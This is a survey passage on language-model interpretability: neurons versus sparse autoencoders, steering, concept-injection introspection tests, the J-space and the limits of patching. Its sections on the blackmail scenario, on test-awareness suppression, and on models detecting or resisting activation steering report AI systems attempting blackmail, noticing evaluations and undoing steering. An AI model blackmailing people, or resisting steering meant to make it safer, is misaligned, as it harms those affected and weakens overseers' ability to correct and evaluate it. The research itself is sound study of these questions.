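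The most direct test uses a model whose components researchers already know. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model built so that each MLP's output is a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. The researchers trained an SAE on the output and a transcoder on the step from input to output, then measured how closely each true vector matched the nearest vector each method found. The average cosine similarity was 52.6% higher for the transcoder. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, the SAE's average was at most about 0.66.

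The SAE therefore only partly recovered the components, even though the model used sparse sums. The transcoder had an advantage because it also received the MLP's input. Ordinary models are less cleanly structured, so the gap between the two methods may be larger or smaller in them.

### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries largely because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues weakened that argument by showing that MLP neurons can form as sparse a set of features as an SAE does. Using neurons also avoids questions about dictionary size and random seeds, since the neurons are already part of the model.

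In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata had worked on the early studies that helped establish the idea. In the best-known example, the image model InceptionV1 appeared to store information about cars across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata reports that no later part of the network reads that combination back out. When Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural features, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

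The essay attributes most remaining confusion to what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron with one function takes on related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. A list of the texts that activate the neuron would look arbitrary to someone who hadn't seen how it developed.

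Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These numbers come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still be included. The weak activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature posed the same difficulty. Cammarata presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

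Africa (2026), briefly summarizing the essay in *David Africa's Shortform*, reports that Cammarata also found that SAEs mostly recover copies of existing neurons. That seems to conflict with results from Claude 3 Sonnet, where most features did not closely match any single neuron. But Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, which sums the outputs of many neurons. An SAE trained on a single MLP layer could give a different result.

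#### How many neurons does a model need?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, examines the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others.

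The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text seldom resembles the passages that activate a neuron. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated activations reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

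These figures are for one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous post (inneratom-ai, 2026), extended the sparsity test to 23 models. With the same limit of 2.9% on the rise in loss, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if all those neurons had clear labels, a person couldn't read all the labels to explain one token. The post doesn't test Cammarata's estimate of 90%, which concerns how clear each neuron is rather than how many a model uses.

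#### Steering with neurons

Each MLP neuron has a fixed output vector, which the MLP multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the residual stream. A researcher can steer the model by adding that vector directly, without training anything or collecting labelled examples.

Two posts from Anthropic in November 2026 examined whether this is practical. The first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), looks at what neurons output as well as what activates them. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its automated description doesn't mention the name, and anyone who read only the activating texts would see two unrelated subjects. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer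 of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that neurons steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on their descriptions, the texts that activate them most, and their outputs. Neurons were generally better than keyword search at identifying harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

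The steering result counts against the view that successful steering proves a dictionary was necessary. It is weaker evidence against the idea that features are directions, since a neuron's output vector is also a direction. The result also fits the earlier finding that researchers steer better when they choose features by their effect on the output.

### Laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, then gave them a lower priority. In its December 2025 statement, Google DeepMind explains that the team had mostly measured progress by how accurately a dictionary of a given sparsity reconstructed activations. The team improved these scores but could not tell what a given error meant for understanding a model. It learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better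 than an ordinary probe, but this turned out to be largely false. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models.

The team now starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and steering vectors, and tries something more complex only when these fail. It concluded that SAEs weren't useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort, not that they were useless. It was also disappointed with attempts, including its own, to reverse-engineer whole networks.

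On 3 December 2026, Anthropic described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at several levels of abstraction.

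Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving tasks without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss problems. Anthropic also needs to explain serious incidents involving its models, which often means working out what a model was representing when it acted. Researchers could use features for this work, so the change is not a rejection of SAEs. In June 2026, Anthropic was still publishing new work on them, including a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

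### Finding concepts nobody looked for

The best remaining argument for SAEs is that they can reveal a concept before anyone has thought to look for it. To make a difference vector, a researcher has to choose a concept and collect examples. With an SAE, the researcher can start from a strange answer and see which features were active. Google DeepMind also considers SAEs powerful for discovery, but says researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it. Its examples of discoveries include a hidden goal in a model and representations of whether the model knows facts about a person or thing.

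Sparse autoencoders can reveal relevant concepts that researchers may not have thought to look for. A researcher investigating Claude 3 Sonnet's claim to have forgotten a word would probably have collected examples of lying, not of people facing dilemmas, and so might have missed the model's internal conflict feature. OpenAI found the toxic persona feature by comparing features before and after fine-tuning, without having to guess that villains and war criminals would be relevant.

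Other methods now compete for this role. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their natural language autoencoders without labelled concepts. The autoencoders' descriptions also revealed traits of users, such as gender or occupation, that could be inferred from the context. In their test with a hidden objective, these autoencoders were more useful than SAEs. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons can also help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. SAEs are still useful for tracking the same feature across many texts, which is harder with free-form descriptions because they can change from one sample to the next.

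Researchers can combine methods in one investigation. If an SAE feature suggests that a model represents inner conflict, they can collect new examples of inner conflict and compute a difference vector from them. If steering with this vector has the same effect as steering with the feature, the finding no longer depends on how one SAE happened to divide up the activations.

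## Whether a model notices a concept switched on inside it

Researchers can also ask a steered model about its own state. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, they saw a possible sign that a model reacts to being steered. Claude 3 Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for writing it, calling itself "a deplorable bot" and writing that it should be eliminated from the internet. The researchers found this unnerving, partly because the self-criticism suggested "an internal conflict of sorts".

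The self-criticism has simpler explanations. It came after the abuse, so the model may only have been reacting to the text in front of it, as it would to abuse from a user. A hatred feature might also make the model write hatefully about itself. Better evidence that a model can detect steering would have to appear before the steering has changed the text.

### Concept injection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released in October 2025) describes an experiment that meets this requirement. For each of 50 words, Lindsey gave a Claude model the prompt "Tell me about [word]", recorded its activations just before it answered, and subtracted the average for other words. Adding the resulting vector to the residual stream, which Lindsey calls concept injection, is ordinary additive steering.

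The new part is asking the model whether it detects an injected "thought" and what that thought is about. In the prompt, this question follows an explanation that a researcher can inject thoughts into the model. The injection starts just before the question and continues through the answer.

A vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to write about bread, so the answer "bread" to "What are you thinking about?" would be little evidence that the model had noticed the vector. But bread has no obvious connection with the word "yes", so to say yes on the right trials when asked whether it detects a thought, the model has to register something about its own state. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the answer was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim *before* mentioning the concept. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything,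 wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported that something was odd, which it could have inferred from its own sentence.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best-performing strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. It produced no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. That result is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below 20%.

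The model therefore usually failed. It rarely reported weak injections, and when an injection was strong, the concept dominated its answer. With "dust" injected strongly, the model described a speck of dust as if looking at it. Even a successful answer may be partly invented, because the model often described how the thought felt, and Lindsey could check only that something had been injected and what it was.

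Whether a model reports an injected concept also depends on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the concept.

In another experiment, which doesn't mention injected thoughts, Lindsey wrote the model's reply for it, using an out-of-place word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the "bread" vector before the forced reply, the model more often claimed that the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. A vector for an unrelated word had less effect, and injecting "bread" after the reply did not have a similar effect. So the model's answer depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on how well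 the word fitted the conversation. This experiment worked best at an earlier layer, which suggests that it relies on a different mechanism.

### A bias towards saying yes

Steering might make a model more inclined to say yes to any question. Trials without an injection can't rule this out, because the bias would appear only under steering. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. The number of yes answers did not rise.

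*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. When only coherent answers are counted, Qwen claimed to detect the injection in 4–54% of trials, depending on the layer, and Llama in 4–32%. Neither claimed to detect anything in trials without an injection (0 of 30 and 0 of 50).

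They also found little bias on plain factual questions, but much more when a strange question was introduced in the same way as the detection question. At one of the better settings for detection, the steered Qwen model said it could feel its hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. Detection rates at the same layers were higher, so the bias doesn't fully explain them, but it could account for a large part. Lindsey's unrelated questions might not have revealed this bias.

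In another control, the steered model read a transcript of the experiment and judged whether a different model had received an injection. It had no evidence either way, yet at many layers it said yes about as often as it did about itself. At some layers it said yes much more often about itself, which Lederman and Mahowald at first took as a sign that the model had direct access to its own state. They became less confident after finding that a longer prompt about the model itself also produced few yes answers, since this meant the length of the transcript could explain the gap.

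*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), which trains small models to detect injections, used a simpler control. It asked Llama 3.1 8B, under injection, whether 1 + 1 = 3, and scored the answer as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Across the settings tested, this score averaged about zero and had a correlation of 0.999 with the score on the detection question. The researchers conclude that there is no general bias. I think the correlation suggests that there is one, since a general bias would move both scores together. A score of zero is also odd, because it means that yes and no were equally likely, and an undisturbed model should strongly favour no.

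Questions that can't be answered "yes" are safer because an inclination to say yes doesn't help the model answer them. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), the model has to pick one of ten positions or "none", and only the first token of its answer counts. The study also describes earlier work in which a bias towards yes explained part of the result on yes-or-no questions, but some ability remained on a harder version with ten sentences.

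### Detecting a change without identifying it

When Qwen reported detecting a thought but named the wrong one, it answered "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words rather than words resembling the injected concept, which suggests that the models don't detect an injection by recognising the concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something has changed without identifying the concept.

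Models probably sometimes name the right concept because steering makes them talk about it, whether or not they notice it. When the researchers stopped steering Qwen at the end of the prompt, it claimed detection almost as often as before, but at later layers it mentioned the concept much less. The timing also fits this explanation, since wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer and correct ones after about 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer.

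This weakens the case that naming the concept is a form of introspection, but not the case that models can detect an injection. They may detect injections more often than they report. In trials where the models denied an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more than in trials without one, and later layers reversed this.

### How training produces the ability

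*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Lindsey worked on, examines where the ability comes from. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. The finished model made no false claims and detected a moderate share of real injections.

The team tested successive versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, all released by its developers, to find which stage of training produced the ability. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. The team then trained the version from just before DPO in several ways. The table gives the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, in percentage points.

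| Further training | Detection minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with shuffled pairs | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed pairs | −21.8 |
| Imitating the better answers only | −13.5 |

Comparing answers seems to matter more than the subject of the answers. The ability appeared no matter which subject area the team removed from the training data.

The researchers traced detection in Gemma to two groups of transcoder features. One group promotes the answer "no" by default, and the other responds to injected vectors and suppresses the first. Similarly, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress a default refusal to answer factual questions.

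The model's detection of injected concepts relies on more than a single direction that pushes it towards answering "yes". If a vector worked only by pushing the model towards "yes", the opposite vector would push it away. The team took pairs of concepts that the model detected well, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and steered the model with the difference. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported an injection whichever vector they subtracted.

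Training a model to refuse requests also appears to hide some of this ability. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh et al., 2026) reports that Rivera and Africa fine-tuned a Qwen model on this task, after which it detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. Singh and colleagues caution that such training may create a new detector for this one task rather than reveal a general ability to introspect.

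### The J-space

If models can report some of their internal states, researchers would like to know which ones. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, looked for activations that a model is ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change at one layer affects the final layer:

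$$J_\ell = \Big\langle \frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}} \Big\rangle$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $t'$ is the same token or a later one. The matrix inside the brackets gives the rate at which each number in the final vector changes with each number in the earlier one. The brackets stand for an average over tokens and 1,000 texts, which removes effects specific to one text and leaves an activation's general tendency to make the model say certain words, now or later.

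Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final activations into logits gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same without $J_\ell$, so it works less well in earlier layers. The J-space is the set of vectors that can be made by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

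#### Swapping and removing words

To swap two words, the researchers exchange the strengths of the two words' directions and leave everything else unchanged. If "spider" has a strength of 5 and "ant" has 1, they become 1 and 5. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 before the swap and 6 after, though neither animal's name appeared in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, a swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

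The team also removed the ten most active word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. With the strongest version, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but it could still classify a text's sentiment and answer multiple-choice exam questions.

In the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in 71% of runs. Removing directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" reduced that share to 3%. The model then attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before, but in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

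#### What the model can and can't report

A method that finds directions by their effect on words will find directions that change a model's verbal output. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested whether other tasks that use the same information also depend on the J-space. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. The model must also have information about the language outside the J-space, and it uses that information to write but not to answer questions about the language.

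The researchers also made concept vectors without the Jacobian lens, using a method like Lindsey's, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside had only 6–7% of the variance but largely controlled the model's answer. The part outside had a small effect, which disappeared when they held the relevant J-space strengths at their normal values. It apparently worked by changing the J-space later in the computation.

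In one version of the injected-thought test, researchers began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name it. Without an injection, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". When the researchers injected "lightning" only while the model was reading the user's message, it named lightning at the right point in its reply and not before. Overall, the model named the injected concept in 54% of trials. Switching off the 1% of attention heads that best copy J-space content between tokens cut this rate to 9%, while switching off random heads did not reduce it.

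This shows that the content of an injection can reach an answer given after the injection stops. It doesn't contradict Lederman and Mahowald's view of detection, because the researchers had supplied the claim of detection themselves. A model that has to complete a sentence about its thought may just choose whichever word is most available.

#### Access without a claim about experience

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to the brain's global workspace. In global workspace theory, information becomes consciously accessible when many processes can use it at once. The paper's example is a plan about where to go shopping, which a person can describe, unlike the unnoticed processing that adjusts posture. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the model has this functional kind of access, and they take no position on whether it has subjective experience.

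They also point out that information in a transformer passes through the layers once for each token, whereas the brain's workspace relies on signals that travel back and forth. Their method is limited to concepts that correspond to single tokens. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary by two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, finds several close parallels, discusses their limits, and proposes further tests.

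Removing J-space content made the model describe its own processing in more mechanical language. It also made the model's description of a person waiting for bad news more mechanical. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, so these results are little evidence of whether the model has experiences itself.

### Introspection or anomaly detection?

Singh and colleagues accept that models can detect injections but question what this shows. A model might represent the fact that it is in an unusual state, or its processing might respond to an irregularity that the model then reports, much as a smoke alarm responds to smoke without representing anything about itself.

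Lindsey had already suggested an anomaly detector as a possible mechanism. Random vectors partly test this, because they disturb the model without standing for a known concept. They had to be much larger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 of 100. So the detector, if there is one, doesn't respond equally to every disturbance. But subtracting a concept vector worked about as well as adding it at a suitable strength, and the thoughts the model then named followed no clear pattern.

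*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* argues that anomaly detection can be introspection if the model's report depends on the internal change, doesn't come from reading the output, and isn't just the injected content turned into words. This is partly a dispute about definitions, but experiments can test whether models distinguish a change to their activations from something odd in the text.

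The evidence is mixed. Lindsey injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, and the model could often name the concept when asked for its thought and repeat the sentence exactly when asked to. However, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models can't reliably distinguish the two kinds of change. It adds two useful controls: sham trials, in which researchers only pretend to intervene, and other disturbances that affect the model as much as the injection does. A model that reports these other disturbances as readily as an injected concept is probably responding to disturbance in general.

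### Correcting course while steered

Some models react to steering without being asked about it. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, occasionally interrupts itself when steered off topic. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports a 3.8% rate of explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right". Twenty-six SAE features seemed to be involved. Ablating them reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%, and controls with random features suggested that the effect was specific to those features.

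These corrections come after the model has begun to write off-topic text, so it could be reacting to its own words, like Claude 3 Sonnet after it wrote racist abuse. That may not be the whole explanation, because the on-topic text the model had just written didn't fully account for its continued resistance to steering. Such resistance could protect a model from someone trying to manipulate its activations, but it could also undo steering meant to make the model safer.

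Rivera and Africa found that a model can detect steering without resisting it. This could complicate experiments that use steering to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, because detecting the steering gives the model a new reason to suspect a test.

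## What steering shows about understanding

Turning up the code error feature made Claude 3 Sonnet report a fault in a correct program. Turning it down made the model carry on as if a real bug were absent. It is tempting to conclude that the model understands what a bug is, but getting from the experiment to that conclusion takes five steps:

1. Information: the feature is active where the concept applies, so the model's activations carry information about the concept.
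2. Effect: changing the feature changes the output in a fitting way, so the direction can cause that behaviour.
3. Use: the unsteered model uses the feature in the same way.
4. Representation: the feature stands for the concept, which means that it can also be wrong.
5. Understanding: the model understands the concept.

Clamping a feature is a direct test only of how that change affects the model's output. Templeton and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from their steering results, calling them compelling evidence that their interpretations of the features match how the model uses them.

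### Information and effect

To show that a feature carries information about a concept, researchers need texts that contain the concept and similar texts that don't. Clamping can't help with this, because the researcher sets the activation and the text no longer affects it.

Carrying information is also an easy standard to meet. The sound of a car's engine carries information about the car's speed, but the car doesn't use the sound. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could likewise respond reliably to something and have no function.

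Steering shows that later layers at least respond to the direction. A close match between the label and the response is unlikely to be luck. A random change to the activations might make a model produce nonsense, but it is unlikely to make it write a Python traceback that cites a particular line. To establish the effect, researchers would still have to count successes over many prompts and compare them with the results of equally large changes along unrelated directions.

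### Clamps outside the natural range

Clamping a feature far above its normal range can have effects that the feature doesn't have in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron in a later layer computes ReLU($a$ − 2), where $a$ is the feature's activation, and $a$ never exceeds 1 in ordinary text. The neuron's value is then always zero on such text, but clamping the feature to 5 raises it to 3. If the neuron promotes words about errors, steering will produce them through a connection that plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour.

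The clamps on the code error and secrecy features, including the negative ones, were all outside the natural range. When the researchers clamped the code error feature to −5 times its maximum, at most a sixth of the change removed existing activation. The rest pushed the vector further in the opposite direction, giving the feature a negative value that the encoder can never produce.

When steering is strong, some of the change in a model's output is probably damage from distorting the residual stream vector. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen strongly suppressed one feature in Qwen3 1.7B, the vector became about 1.5 times as long and turned about 50 degrees from its original direction. Steering in random directions that caused the same amount of distortion reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third.

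One reply is that strong clamps only make up for missing related features, but this is untested in Claude 3 Sonnet. Measuring the effect at many clamp strengths, including some in the feature's natural range, would give a better answer. If the effect shrinks steadily as the clamp approaches that range, the strong clamp probably exaggerates something the model really does.

Steering a feature more strongly doesn't always produce more of the same effect. Of the features that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested, one responded steadily as they increased the strength, but the feature for AI disclaimers switched to a different effect. A third appeared to switch too, but the model had only broken down. Weaker steering avoids some of this problem and can still have a large effect. For example, the "desperate" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 greatly increased blackmail at a strength of one twentieth of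 the typical length of an activation vector.

### What would show that the model uses a feature

Evidence that a model uses a feature has to come from how the model behaves without strong steering. Researchers can ablate a feature that is active on an ordinary prompt, or replace its activation with the value from a similar prompt, and see whether the output changes as expected.

Templeton and colleagues did this for some features. In the prompt where John says he wants to be alone, they measured how much each feature contributed to predicting "sad" rather than "happy" as the next word. The two features with the largest ablation effects were for a desire to be alone and for sadness. Several of the most active features were less informative, such as one for the word "be" in "want to be". They also used attribution to study why the model refused to explain how to make methamphetamine. A feature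 for harm in general contributed most to the word "cannot".

The main experiments on the code error and secrecy features were clamps, so they don't provide this kind of evidence.

Ablation can also understate how much a model uses a feature, because other features may compensate. In Munigety's study of GPT-2 small, ablating a name feature reduced an average lead of 3.7 logits by about 0.7, so the feature contributed to the answer but wasn't necessary for it. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a feature, though a large and specific effect is good evidence that it does.

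### Pathways the model does not normally use

Even an intervention that stays within the natural range can mislead researchers. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied activation patching, in which researchers run a model on one input and replace some of its activations with those from a run on another input. They showed that patching along a direction can have the expected effect even when the model doesn't normally use that direction.

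Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden values:

$$\mathbf{h} = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The signal passes through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ also equals $x$, but the output doesn't depend on it. The value $h_2$ is always zero, but changing it would change the output.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from a run with an input of 5. Patching $h_3$ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Now take the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, which is $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), so patching along $\mathbf{v}$ gives

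$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{patched}} = (1,0,1) + \big((4,0,4)\cdot\mathbf{v}\big)\,\mathbf{v} = (1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1)$$

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as before. The $h_1$ part of the direction picks up the difference between the inputs and the $h_2$ part turns it into an effect on the output, although neither part does anything in the normal network.

Ablation doesn't expose the problem here. Removing the component along $\mathbf{v}$ from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of 0, which makes it look as though $\mathbf{v}$ carried the whole signal. Clamping can mislead even more easily, because the researcher supplies the value and no longer needs $h_1$. Setting $h_2$ to 2 alone produces an output of 5.

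#### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small. The model had to finish a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, so the right next word is the recipient's name. They trained a direction to make the model choose the wrong name when they patched along it from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. They did this in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream after that layer.

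The table shows how much patching reduced the correct name's lead. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. The middle row shows the results after removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output or, for the residual stream, the part that the main attention heads for this task don't read.

| What the researchers patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
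|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the direction's effect depended on a part of it that has no effect by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly helped the model choose the right name. The residual stream direction easily passed the same checks.

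The most worrying result came from replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. A search still found a direction that changed the answer when patched, and its effect was even stronger. Successful patching therefore can't show that an MLP layer learned anything about the task.

#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these directions illusions and regard them as facts about how a network distributes information. Copying a number could also be described as computing $x - x + x$, which copies it in two ways at once, and linear algebra gives no reason to prefer either description.

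They also show that the test can reject a good direction. In the small network, $h_3$ itself has a part that can't affect the output, because lowering $h_2$ by 1 and raising $h_3$ by 2 cancel out. When they removed that part, patching from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5.

This counterexample depends on Wu and colleagues not rescaling the shortened direction to length one. The original code does rescale it, which makes $h_3$ pass the test, but the misleading direction $\mathbf{v}$ then passes too, because a network with one output has only one connected direction. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish $h_3$ from $\mathbf{v}$ in this network. GPT-2's MLP layer feeds into 768 dimensions, so the problem needn't arise there.

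Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the model's answers. A large percentage reduction in the right name's lead can also reflect a small change in probability. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues respond that three such contributions together would be enough to change the answer.

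Both sides find that the MLP layer contributes little to this task and that the residual stream carries the relevant information. Geiger also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). The remaining dispute is partly about description. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the small network's hidden space would make $\mathbf{v}$ look like the normal pathway. Their case against the MLP direction relies on treating a model's layers and attention heads as meaningful parts.

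#### What this means for the Claude features

The objection is weaker against the features in Claude 3 Sonnet than against a direction trained to change an answer. These features come from the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend looking because everything earlier layers have computed at a token position passes through it. An SAE also learns its directions from variation in ordinary activations, without using their effect on the output. In the small network, $h_2$ never varies, so nothing in training would push an SAE to learn a direction that includes it.

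Strong clamping can cause a similar problem even when the direction is an ordinary one. Pushing a direction to five times its maximum value can activate later neurons that it never activates in normal use.

### Several directions with the same effect

Successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction. To a first approximation, adding $c$ units of a direction $\mathbf{d}$ changes one token's lead over another by $c\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{g})$, where $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of that lead, so any direction with the same value of $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{g}$ steers equally well. With the earlier toy values of $\mathbf{g}$ = (1, 0.5, 0.25), the bridges feature (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the unrelated direction (0, 1, 0) both give 0.5, even though they are 53 degrees apart.

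The same thing happens in real models. Makelov and colleagues used a gradient to find another residual stream direction for the order of the names. It was about 39 degrees from the trained direction, but patching along it also reduced the correct name's lead by more than 100%. The three features that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered together were nearly at right angles, with cosines between −0.02 and 0.24, yet each seemed to steer the same kind of content.

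More tests can narrow the choice, because $\mathbf{g}$ differs from prompt to prompt. If it were (1, 0.5, 0.5) on a second prompt, the bridges feature would score 0.7 and the other direction would still score 0.5. Fewer directions have the right effect on many prompts and many different outputs than on a single prompt and output.

Both Claude features have some evidence of this kind. In five cases, including code errors and secrecy, Templeton and colleagues could steer with the feature but not with a difference vector made from a few examples. This rules out one simple alternative for each feature.

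The fact that several directions can steer a model toward the same concept matters less for whether the model understands the concept than for where the concept is located. If ten directions related to code errors all steer the model, there is no reason to single out one as *the* code error direction. But the model could still represent code errors, perhaps in a space with several dimensions.

### When does a feature represent something?

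*Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for when a model's activations represent a property of its input, such as whether a program contains an error. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

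The last criterion separates a representation from a mere effect, because only a representation can be wrong. A map can show a river in the wrong place, for example, but smoke from a smoke machine doesn't misrepresent fire. If the code error feature represents errors, it should sometimes be active on correct code and cause the model to go wrong.

Clamping can produce the kind of mistake one would expect if the feature were wrongly signalling an error, such as the traceback for the correct `add` function. But researchers set the feature's activation themselves, at a strength the model never produces. A mistake that occurred without clamping would be better evidence, and the feature's response to the harmless call to print "hello" −1 times may be one.

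This is a false alarm if the feature represents "this code will fail", but correct if it represents "something is wrong with this code". A researcher can turn any apparent mistake into a success by widening the label, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. To avoid this, the label must be justified by something besides the texts that activate the feature. One option is to ask which label explains why the model succeeds when the feature is right and fails when it is wrong.

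The same approach helps with the objection that a feature may only predict the kind of text that follows, such as an error message. A feature can both predict the message and indicate whether the code contains an error, because detecting the error is an effective way to predict the message. When the two differ, the interpretation depends on which one later layers use.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation criterion because a mostly inaccurate representation can still help a system succeed. An animal that treats every shadow as a predator is nearly always wrong but may live longer than one that waits to be sure. The paper also objects to tying representation to a task because this makes the claims less general.

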